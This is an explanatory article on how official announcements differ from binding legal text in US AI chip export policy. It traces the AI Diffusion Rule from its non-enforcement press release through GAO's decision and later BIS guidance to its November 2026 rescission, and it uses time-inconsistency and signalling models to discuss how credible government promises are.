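# Weighing government announcements against legal text in AI policy

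## Announcements, legal texts and what makes a government promise believable

On 13 May 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation that set up worldwide licensing for exports of advanced AI chips. The rule stayed in the federal regulations for another eighteen months, until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026. In between, exporters were subject to a rule that the department had said it would not enforce.

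In AI policy, announcements often differ from the legal text. An announcement is any official statement of policy that does not itself amend a statute or regulation, such as a press release, speech, social media post, fact sheet or interview. The legal text is the statute or regulation in force, as printed in the official record. When the two differ, companies, US states and foreign governments have to decide how much weight to give the announcement. Part of the answer is legal and depends on what kind of document the announcement is and who can reverse it. The rest depends on whether the promise is believable, a question that economists and scholars of diplomacy have studied for decades.

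### Official acts, from statute to social media post

In rough order of legal force, American federal policy takes these forms:

| Act | Who makes it | Who can undo it | How fast | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses over a veto | Congress, by a later statute; courts, if it breaches the Constitution | Usually months or years | Everyone it covers, officials included |
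| Regulation | An agency, using power that Congress gave it | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; courts | Usually months or years, sometimes days | Everyone it covers, and the agency until it changes the rule |
| Executive order | The president | Any sitting president; Congress, if the power came from a statute; courts | The same day | Mostly federal officials; others only as far as the underlying power reaches |
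| Formal guidance | An agency | The agency; Congress; sometimes courts | Days or weeks | Usually nobody in law; in practice, agency staff and cautious firms |
| Enforcement memorandum | An agency head or other senior official | The same official, a superior or a successor | The same day | Staff under that official |
| Press release | Any agency or the White House | The same office | The same day | Nobody, unless it carries a decision |
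| Social media post | Any official with an account | The same official | Minutes | Nobody |

An executive order can have the force of law, as a statute does, but a later president can revoke it without anyone's consent. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service introduction, gives an example. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009. Congress could have settled the matter by statute, but a president can veto a bill that would end an order he likes, and one study that Richards cites puts the share of executive orders Congress has modified below 4%. An order also has no legal effect, however firmly it is worded, unless it rests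 on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president.

Regulations normally change slowly, because the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Export controls are an important exception for AI, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce skip the proposal and the comments. In September 2025 the department published a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In November it suspended that rule for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Each step was a published amendment, so exporters did not have to follow the affiliates rule during the suspension. Commerce could apparently have suspended the chip rule the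 same way in May 2025, but it issued a press release instead, so the licensing requirements stayed in the regulations.

Guidance ranks below regulation because it skips that procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), it consists of interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads the law, and policy statements, which explain how it plans to use its discretion. Policy statements are not binding. Lawyers disagree about whether interpretive rules are, and courts don't rely on the label alone for either kind. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC refused to review Environmental Protection Agency guidance on mining permits because state authorities could ignore it. It did review the agency's guidance on air-pollution monitoring, despite a standard disclaimer that the document was not binding, because state authorities had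 to act on it.

An agency can issue guidance quickly and withdraw it just as quickly. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew nearly seventy guidance documents at once. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) told practitioners that the underlying statutes and regulations had not changed, and that the bureau could restore the documents just as easily. Guidance can also narrow an earlier announcement. On 31 May 2026 Commerce clarified that a licence duty dating from November 2023, covering chip exports to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they are located, had applied all along. An exporter who had taken the May 2025 press release as a general suspension of chip controls had misread it, a point Greenberg Traurig's note to clients makes in its title, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

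Agencies use enforcement memoranda to tell staff which violations to pursue. The best guide to the limits of these memoranda is *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The decision compares several earlier instructions. In 2018 the Justice Department ordered "zero tolerance" for illegal border crossings, and the Education Department later gave student borrowers a twelve-month grace period during which payments stayed due and interest kept accruing. GAO had found that neither changed the underlying obligations. Commerce's chip announcement, however, set aside a whole rule for everyone it covered, so GAO classed the non-enforcement policy as a "rule" in its own right under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress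 before they take effect.

A press release can therefore have more legal effect than its format suggests, but it is a poor way to set out law because it rarely deals with details. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another client note, describes a long uncertainty over the parts of the chip rule that had only written older guidance into the regulations. The November 2026 rule ended that uncertainty by keeping a few provisions and deleting the rest.

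Posts and interviews have legal effect indirectly, as evidence. When a federal appeals court considered President Trump's order on "sanctuary" cities, it used his and his administration's public statements to establish what the order meant. The Attorney General had issued a memorandum interpreting the order narrowly, but the court did not defer to it, partly because it contradicted the order's words and partly because it seemed to be a response to the lawsuit. When officials soften a legal text through a separate statement, judges may still follow the text itself.

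European Union law works differently from American law at almost every level. An EU regulation such as the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, is closer to an American statute than to an American regulation. The European Commission proposes it, the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopt it, and it then applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a goal and leaves national parliaments to pass laws to achieve it. No one in the EU has a general power to issue anything like an American executive order. The Commission can fill in details only where a law authorises it to, and Parliament or the Council can block some of those measures. National authorities handle much of the enforcement, so a promise of leniency from the Commission does not bind a regulator in Ireland or Poland. In one respect, the EU is stricter with officials than the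 US is. Its Court of Justice has held, in competition cases, that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines without good reasons.

### Leniency, threats and future law

Knowing which source ranks higher is not enough to decide what to do when an announcement conflicts with a legal text, because the consequences of guessing wrong depend on which way the announcement differs from the text.

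An announcement may promise leniency that the legal text does not give. A firm that relies on that promise is still breaking a rule in force. It is safe only if the government does not change its mind before the limitation period, the time allowed for bringing a case, runs out. The May 2025 press release made such a promise.

A government may also use an announcement to threaten a ban or penalty that no statute authorises, or that a statute authorises only in narrower circumstances. The law then favours the firm, and the more serious mistake is to give in too early. Resisting is still risky, because a lawsuit takes time, customers may leave while it runs, and a company that sells to the government depends on officials who can lawfully make things difficult for it in many ways.

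Governments also promise to change the law, whether through a new bill, a delay, a repeal, or pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. The existing law stays fully in force, and nobody has offered to overlook breaches of it. The usual problem is timing. A company stops preparing for a deadline because officials say it will move, but the legislature does not finish in time and the original deadline still applies.

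A single document can contain both a final policy and a plan. Commerce's press release announced an immediate non-enforcement policy and promised a formal rescission later, and GAO treated the two separately. It found that the non-enforcement policy was final and counted as a rule, but that the rescission was only planned, so Congress had nothing to review yet. Readers of official statements on AI can make the same distinction sentence by sentence.

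### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government promise can fail even when the officials making it mean it. In their model, the promise fails even though the policymaker is well informed and wants exactly what the public wants.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the best thing to do is protect them with dams and levees. People who understand this build there whatever the government said beforehand, and the government then protects them. Patents work similarly. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise its inventor a monopoly, but afterwards society does best if everyone may copy it. Economists use the term time inconsistency for cases like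 these, where the best promise to make today is no longer the best one to keep once others have acted.

The mathematics fits in two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what firms and households do in each period, π₁ and π₂ the policies, and S the social benefit that depends on all four. People in the first period look ahead, so x₁ depends on the policy they expect in the second. A government choosing π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as settled and picks the π₂ at which

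∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ at the outset would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term measures how expectations of later policy change earlier behaviour, and the value of that change. By the second period the earlier behaviour has already happened, so a government that decides afresh leaves the term out, even if it is neither short-sighted nor dishonest.

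In a simple game, a government promises to treat an AI investment gently, and a firm decides whether to invest 10. The firm gets back 15 if the government keeps its promise and 6 if it doesn't. The government gains 5 by keeping the promise, 8 by breaking it after the firm invests, and nothing if the firm stays out.

| Outcome | Firm's net gain | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not invest | 0 | 0 |
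| Firm invests, government keeps promise | 5 | 5 |
| Firm invests, government breaks promise | −4 | 8 |

Once the firm has invested, the government gets 8 by breaking its promise and 5 by keeping it, so it breaks the promise. The firm sees this coming and expects to lose 4 if it invests, so it stays out. Both end with nothing because the government is free to break its promise. If the firm could trust the promise, both would get 5.

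A penalty for breaking the promise changes the outcome only if it is greater than 3. With a penalty of 2, the government still gets 6 by breaking its promise, compared with 5 by keeping it. With a penalty above 3, breaking the promise yields less than 5, so the government keeps its word, the firm invests, and the penalty is never imposed. Compensation also works. If the government had to pay the firm 4 after a breach, the firm would get its 10 back and the government would be left with 4, less than the 5 it gets by keeping its promise.

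A firm can have reason to invest without being certain that the government will keep its promise. If it puts the chance of a kept promise at p, investing is worthwhile when 15p + 6(1 − p) is more than 10, so p must be above 4/9, or about 44%. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the firm would instead lose everything after a broken promise, p would have to be above two-thirds.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, defines commitment as binding oneself so that backing out would be impossible or would carry significant costs. A commitment is credible when others believe the party will follow through. The report calls the ability to commit "dual-use". For governments, whatever makes a promise of leniency believable can also make a threat believable.

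Concern for its reputation can deter a government from breaking a promise. Suppose the game repeats every year and no firm ever invests again after a breach. The government gains 8 once if it breaks the promise and 5 a year if it keeps it. Any government that values next year's gains at three-eighths or more of this year's then does at least as well by keeping the promise. Ministers who expect to leave office soon may well value future gains less than that, and their successors may not regard the promise as their own.

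Law can make a promise harder to break, and do so more dependably, by requiring other people's consent. Political scientists call a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy a veto player, a term George Tsebelis developed in *Veto Players* (2002). He argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences diverge. Repealing a US statute ordinarily requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree, while a single office can withdraw a press release. A veto player who wants the promise kept can stop the government from breaking it, which is better than a penalty for breaking it. When one disciplined party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, the formal number of veto players overstates the protection.

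Veto players make an existing statute dependable because they can block its repeal, but they can also block a promised statute from passing. A president's promise that Congress will pre-empt state AI laws is therefore weak, though a pre-emption statute, once passed, would be hard to repeal.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In the investment game, everyone knows the government's payoffs. Outsiders usually have to guess at them, partly from announcements. A statement is cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows that how much cheap talk can convey depends on how closely the interests of speaker and listener agree.

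Suppose an agency knows how strictly it will enforce a rule, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), while firms consider every level equally likely. Firms want their compliance effort to match the level, and the agency wants them to exceed it by 0.1. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual effort and the effort it wants. If firms believed exact figures, the agency would add 0.1 to every figure, so exact figures cannot be believable. A cruder message can be believable. Suppose the agency says "lenient" when the true level is under 0.3 and "strict" when it is higher, and firms respond with efforts of 0.15 and 0.65, the middle of each range. At a true level of 0.3 the agency wants an effort of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by misreporting the level. This agency can convey at most two grades. If it wanted firms to exceed the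 level by 0.25 or more, its announcements would carry no information.

A vague announcement may therefore deserve more belief than a precise one from the same office, and the first thing to establish when reading either is what the office wants its audience to do.

When interests diverge too far for talk to be credible, a government can send a costly signal, an action too costly for a government that did not mean to follow through. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they ensure they will suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public pledge that voters will punish them for abandoning. They sink costs when they take an action, such as mobilising troops, that is costly up front whatever happens next. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying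 their hands, even though this raises the risk of war.

The two are not interchangeable for promises of the kind in the investment game. Money already spent does not reduce the later temptation to break the promise: a government that burned 4 last year still gains 3 by breaking its word this year. Up-front spending could help only by revealing whether the government is sincere, and in this game it can't. A sincere government gains 5 from the firm's investment and would burn up to 5 to get it, while a bluffer gains 8 and would burn up to 8. Any sum large enough to deter the bluffer would therefore deter the sincere government too. Sunk costs distinguish sincere parties from bluffers only where the sincere party values the prize more, as a state that is truly willing to fight for a territory does, or where the signal costs the bluffer more.

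Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more types by distinguishing signals by when their cost falls and whether it depends on later conduct. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due in future, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. They raise their own time-inconsistency problem, since a government may stop paying. Reducible costs are paid at the outset and recovered if the signaller follows through. In the investment game, a deposit of 4 that is refunded if the promise is kept solves the problem, because keeping the promise then yields 5 and breaking it yields 4. In Quek's experiments, low-cost sunk, tied-hands and installment signals were no more persuasive than costless ones, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments tested perceptions of credibility in international relations,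 so applying the results to how a company's lawyers read a regulator is a guess, though a reasonable one.

Real actions combine the two types of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops sinks costs and also ties hands by raising the chance of winning a war, and showed that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. An expensive action is therefore evidence of intent but can still mislead.

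Commerce's press release on the chip rule scores poorly on most of these measures. It was easy to issue and needed no other body's agreement, and the department later told GAO that the release merely informed the public how Commerce intended to use its enforcement discretion. The promise was believable mainly because a reversal would have angered chipmakers and allied governments, and because the administration itself disliked the rule.

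## Finding out what an announcement changed in law: the AI Diffusion Rule

Readers can find out what an official announcement has changed by making five checks in order. The first is who issued it and under what power, and the second is which verb describes the action taken. The third is what the official register and the current regulations contain. The fourth is which duties officials say have lapsed, and the fifth is whether the same provisions contain older duties. The AI Diffusion Rule is a good practice case because readers, including lawyers and journalists, made mistakes at several of these steps.

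The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's note to clients, gives 15 May 2025 as both the last day for comments and the date by which exporters had to comply with most of the rule. They had until 15 January 2026 to comply with the rest.

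Earlier regulations had required a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries. The new rule required one worldwide, then relaxed the requirement by tier. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, Tier 1 countries were exempt, Tier 2 countries could expect approval, and Tier 3 countries such as China could expect refusal. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and created several licence exceptions. It also moved some existing duties from one part of the regulations to another, which looked like a routine reorganization but later caused the worst of the confusion.

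### The issuer and the verb

The Export Control Reform Act gives the president power over exports and directs him to use it mainly through Commerce. BIS could therefore write the rule, amend it, and tell its own staff how to enforce it, so the press release of 13 May 2025 came from the office with authority over the rule. GAO also checked whose authority Commerce had used, because the Congressional Review Act covers statements by agencies and the president is not an agency. It concluded that Commerce had used its own statutory authority rather than merely passing on a presidential decision.

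An office with the power to rescind a rule can still issue a document that does not rescind it. Commerce published the press release as a web page on 13 May and as a PDF dated 12 May. According to the web page, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while according to the PDF it had "initiated" one. Announcing a rescission can mean reporting one that has happened or promising one to come, but initiating a rescission can only mean starting it. Commerce later told GAO that it had meant the start of a rulemaking process, which fits the PDF better.

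Early accounts of the announcement differed on the same point. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department had rescinded the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) used the word "initiated" in its text but not in its headline. Akin, a law firm, added three days later that BIS had published an updated release, which is a reason to save a dated copy of any announcement before acting on it. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* was the most careful of these accounts, describing an intention to rescind and an instruction not to enforce the rule in the meantime. But Reed Smith also told clients that the rule was due to take effect on 15 May, when in fact it had been in effect since 13 January and 15 May was the compliance date.

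Commerce announced that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, had instructed enforcement staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This was the only completed act on the rule in the release. BIS also planned to publish a notice formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement. Commerce described the rule's requirements in the past tense, so readers could easily mistake the planned rescission for a completed one.

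### The register and the regulations

American agencies publish rules in the daily Federal Register, and the Code of Federal Regulations organizes the resulting text by subject. To check whether an announcement changed the law, a reader can search the register for a document that amends the relevant provisions, then read those provisions in the current code. According to the register's website, its web version does not give legal notice to the public, so a firm that intends to rely on an entry should download the official PDF.

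When BIS suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies in November 2025, the entry in the Federal Register (2025) listed the five parts of the regulations affected and gave the start and end dates. BIS published no such entry for the AI Diffusion Rule. In February 2026 Commerce sent a draft replacement to the White House for review, and in March it withdrew the draft. Neither step changed anyone's duties, because a rule goes through that review before publication. GAO checked the online code in April 2026 and found that it still contained the worldwide licence requirement, the controls on model weights and a related warning to exporters.

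| Date | Event | Did the regulations change? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | A licence duty for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere takes effect | Yes |
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect and moves part of that duty | Yes |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce issues the press release | No |
| 15 May 2025 | The main compliance date passes | No |
| 15 January 2026 | The remaining compliance date passes | No |
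| February–March 2026 | Commerce sends a draft replacement to the White House and withdraws it | No |
| 12 May 2026 | GAO issues its decision | No |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS issues guidance on the November 2023 duty | No |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS publishes a rule that rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds new controls | Yes |

### How GAO classified the press release

On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announced rescission was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. GAO asked Commerce for its legal views in December, received them on 30 January 2026, and issued decision B-337935 on 12 May.

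The Congressional Review Act takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules. A rule is an agency statement that applies in future, to everyone or to named parties, and that carries out, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or describes how the agency works. The Congressional Review Act excludes rules about particular parties, rules on internal management or staffing, and rules of internal procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of people or organizations outside the agency.

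GAO first excluded the planned rescission from its analysis, because Commerce conceded it had not taken the formal steps required to rescind a regulation. GAO had applied the same reasoning in 2024 to draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had asked for comments and planned to revise the draft.

The non-enforcement policy met every part of the definition of a rule. It was an agency statement that applied going forward to everyone subject to the AI Diffusion Rule, and it carried out a change in policy. Commerce had three arguments against treating it as a rule.

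One argument was that the policy was not final under a test that the federal appeals court in Washington applied in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018). An agency action is final under that test only if it both completes the agency's decision-making and either settles rights or obligations or has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use the test to decide when a private party may sue an agency, while the Congressional Review Act concerns Congress's oversight of agencies.

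Commerce also argued that the release only told the public how the department meant to use its discretion while a longer process ran. GAO answered that an interim step, such as a draft open for comment, has to belong to some procedure, and that Commerce had not identified one. The directive to staff was already complete. Commerce had lost a similar argument in 2024, when it said a notice inviting grant applications was preliminary because the real decisions would come with the awards. GAO held that the notice had already settled the process and the criteria.

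The strongest argument for Commerce was that GAO had accepted other enforcement choices. Besides the "zero tolerance" memorandum and the grace period for student borrowers, Commerce could point to GAO's 2023 decision on the programme that sent some migrants back to Mexico to await their hearings. GAO held that the Department of Homeland Security had not changed the migrants' legal rights by ending the programme, because the immigration statutes still determined who could enter. GAO thought the chip announcement was closer to a press statement it had ruled on in January 2026, in which the regulator of credit unions excused some of them from reporting their income from overdraft fees. That statement had removed a duty and encouraged firms to behave differently. Commerce had also told GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties",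 which GAO used against it because this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the department had only organised its own work.

GAO's reasoning has a weak point here, because it held both that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect and that the non-enforcement policy altered the obligations under it. A critic could answer that a duty still in the code has not changed, just as the student borrowers' duty to pay had not. GAO's distinction depends on practical effect. The borrowers still owed money throughout a grace period with a fixed end, whereas Commerce stopped enforcing the whole rule for everyone, with no end date, and kept none of its consequences. That seems a sound place to draw the line, but it is a matter of degree, and an agency that set an expiry date and kept some duties in force might not cross it.

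The law firm Pillsbury, which analysed the decision for exporters, noted that GAO had confirmed that BIS had never sent the press release to Congress and had not said whether it would. By GAO's reasoning, the non-enforcement policy had therefore not lawfully taken effect, and the AI Diffusion Rule still fully bound exporters a year after Commerce told them to disregard it.

GAO's opinion had limited practical consequences. GAO advises Congress and cannot order Commerce to enforce anything, and the Act bars courts from reviewing an agency's omissions under it. If Commerce had submitted the release to Congress, Congress would have had 60 days to use a fast procedure to pass a resolution striking it down and barring any substantially similar policy. But the resolution would have needed enough votes to override a veto or the signature of the president, whose own administration had issued the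 policy. Even a successful resolution would not have compelled BIS to open any cases.

Law firms gave different advice after the decision. Pillsbury recommended that exporters keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because the text was in force and no legally valid act had excused anyone from it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* described the failure to notify Congress as a procedural irregularity that left the position unchanged for companies following the pre-2025 rules. Baker McKenzie's prediction of what BIS would do was very probably right, but Pillsbury was describing what a later administration could find in the code.

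### Older duties in the same provisions

Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule but did not list the duties this covered. Readers have to identify them by comparing the rule with the regulations in force the day before it took effect, and classifying each provision as new, changed or merely moved. The provisions GAO counted as new include the worldwide chip licence, the authorisation for model weights, a warning to exporters that certain training of controlled models might signal diversion, and new licence exceptions. Exceptions can benefit exporters, so a promise not to enforce a rule can put benefits in doubt along with burdens.

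The moved item was a duty that BIS had created in October 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November, addressed the risk that Chinese companies would buy chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. It required a licence for sales to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the buyer itself was located. BIS put this requirement in section 744.23 of the export regulations, among the controls on particular end users.

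The duty covered two grades of chip, which the regulations label ".a" (the more powerful) and ".b". In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put ".a" chips under a new worldwide licence requirement in section 742.6. Because that requirement also covered Chinese subsidiaries, BIS removed ".a" chips from section 744.23 and left ".b" chips there.

An exporter in June 2025 might have an order for ".a" chips from a company in Malaysia whose parent is in Beijing. Section 744.23 now mentions only ".b" chips. The ".a" chips are in section 742.6, under the worldwide licence. That licence is the main part of the rule that Commerce has told its staff not to enforce. Malaysia was not among the destinations that required a licence before 2025. The exporter could conclude that the sale needs no licence, and each step of that reasoning would have some support in the text or the press release.

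The conclusion should still have worried a careful reader, because it meant that a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones. No regulator would have chosen that, and the same press release announced measures to strengthen chip controls. When a reading produces a result that the issuing office plainly would not want, an exporter has good reason to ask the office before shipping.

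On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS responded to recent questions by confirming in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it still enforced the 2023 duty for ".a" chips. The duty predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy did not cover it. BIS also described the May 2025 announcement as a promise not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". Less than three weeks earlier, GAO had described the announced policy as covering the entire rule.

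Law firms had seen the confusion among their clients. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) presents the guidance as a response to it, and Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a blanket safe harbour and to investigate where their customers' parent companies were based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials disagreed about whether any gap had existed. It put the possible gap at 18 months, but the guidance came about twelve and a half months after the press release.

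The guidance settled whether the duty applied but left its form in dispute. A promise not to enforce a rule can leave a new duty unenforced, but it cannot restore words that the rule deleted. By May 2026 the section that had covered ".a" chips in 2023 no longer mentioned them, so BIS had to rest the duty on section 742.6, which the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains the difference. Under the 2023 text an exporter needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company, which in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. Section 742.6 has no such condition, so an exporter could break the rule without any fault if a customer lied about its ownership.

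Baker McKenzie read the position differently and described a "snapback" to the 2023 control. The guidance cites section 742.6 in terms, so Hogan Lovells has the better of the argument on the text. The three possible readings lead to quite different results for the Malaysian order:

| Reading of the May 2025 announcement | Does the sale of ".a" chips need a licence? | Must the exporter know about the Chinese parent? |
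|---|---|---|
| BIS ignores the whole worldwide licence in section 742.6 | Not in practice | Does not arise |
| The 2023 text in section 744.23 comes back | Yes | Yes |
| BIS enforces section 742.6 for Chinese-headquartered buyers only (the May 2026 guidance) | Yes | No |

BIS said it was continuing an old duty, but it was enforcing the stricter version from the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter in 2025 who correctly concluded that the 2023 requirement was still in force, and asked customers the questions the 2023 text called for, could still have failed to comply.

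The guidance also left unclear whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent". Baker McKenzie noted that lawyers had wondered about this since 2023, and that BIS arguably prolonged the debate by using the plural in one sentence and the singular in others. Data centres that had already received chips without the right licence got partial relief. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations generally bars anyone who knows that an item was exported unlawfully from using, storing or servicing it, so a data centre could in principle have had to switch off its own servers. BIS told "bona fide operators" that the guidance did not require them to stop, "until further notice". It did not define the phrase, and the relief did not extend to the sellers.

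BIS also added a sentence referring sellers to section 764.5, the procedure by which firms report their own violations in the hope of lighter treatment. The reference implies that some shipments made since May 2025 were unlawful. An exporter who believed the press release might have a defence, depending on the law of reliance and the limitation period.

### What the November 2026 rule did

In the press release for the document that ended the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2026) described a rule on remote access to advanced chips but mentioned neither the rescission nor the new licences for five countries. Commerce had announced the rescission in 2025, before it happened, but left it out of the 2026 release. BIS also stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual. Legally it is still a Commerce regulation, made under Commerce's authority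 and printed in Commerce's part of the code. A company trying to guess how officials will interpret it, or whether they will change it, might want to ask those two offices as well as Commerce.

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 19 November 2026 "formally rescinds" the regulations that carried out the AI Diffusion Rule, with effect from that date. The earlier documents did not use that verb. Readers searching the rule should know that it uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where older rules have "artificial intelligence" and "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.

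Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, lists the parts of the rule that were repealed: the worldwide licence, the country tiers and their limits on computing power, the controls on model weights, two licence exceptions and the scheme for approved foreign data centres. Gayed presents this as a great deregulation. The repealing document did remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it kept some of it and added new controls.

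Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that survived: a licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of a rule that brings certain foreign-made chips under American control when they depend on American technology. Both date from January 2025 and stayed in the code throughout the eighteen months of non-enforcement. A firm that had deleted the AI Diffusion Rule from its compliance manual in May 2025 would have had to put these parts back.

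BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers chips more likely to be diverted than in other countries. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporter files reports, and Gayed gives 1 December 2026 as the start of the first monthly reporting cycle. The Malaysian order from June 2025 would therefore need a licence if placed in December 2026, even if the buyer's parent were in Kuala Lumpur.

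A single official document can also mix legal text with announcements, as this rule does. A Federal Register rule has an explanatory preamble followed by instructions that amend the code, and only the instructions change the regulations. In the preamble, BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed import restrictions and tighter licensing among the possible responses. This warning is a statement of intent with no legal force yet, although it appears in the Federal Register under the same heading as binding law. Some of the binding text may change too, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and can revise an interim final rule afterwards.

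The rule makes this statement about the years before its publication: "The AI Diffusion Rule has never been enforced." That is consistent with Commerce's instruction to its staff, but it does not mean that the AI Diffusion Rule was never in force. It also fits poorly with the May guidance, in which BIS stated that a licence requirement continued to apply under a provision that came from the AI Diffusion Rule. The two statements agree only if that requirement counts as the 2023 requirement moved to a new provision.

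### Remote access and past conduct

A company can use a chip without owning or importing it by renting time on a machine in somebody else's data centre. For years BIS treated this as outside export controls. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's alert, traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. Because the hardware stayed in place and the customer received results, BIS saw no export. A Chinese company could therefore go to a third country's data centre and rent advanced chips that it could not have imported.

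The November rule narrows this considerably. BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that are networked to work as one are counted together. An operator also needs a licence if its existing chips start serving such customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export.

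Some remote access stays outside the controls. Wiley concludes that the rule does not entirely overturn the older opinions, and BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

Operators who were already serving Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is an odd sanction, because the usual penalty for exporting without a licence is a fine or prosecution, whereas here BIS threatens to cut off an operator's later supplies. The wording is consistent with the service having been lawful until then and the government now wanting to bring it under licence. It is also consistent with BIS doubting the service's legality but preferring not to litigate.

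Elsewhere in the rule, BIS takes a firmer position on past conduct, making what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. Operators can reply with the history set out by Wiley. They were told in two published opinions over five years that providing computing capacity was outside the regulations, and BIS did not narrow that position by regulation until November 2026. The preamble also supports them, since it calls the restrictions new and describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS would not have needed to extend the existing controls if they had already covered remote access.

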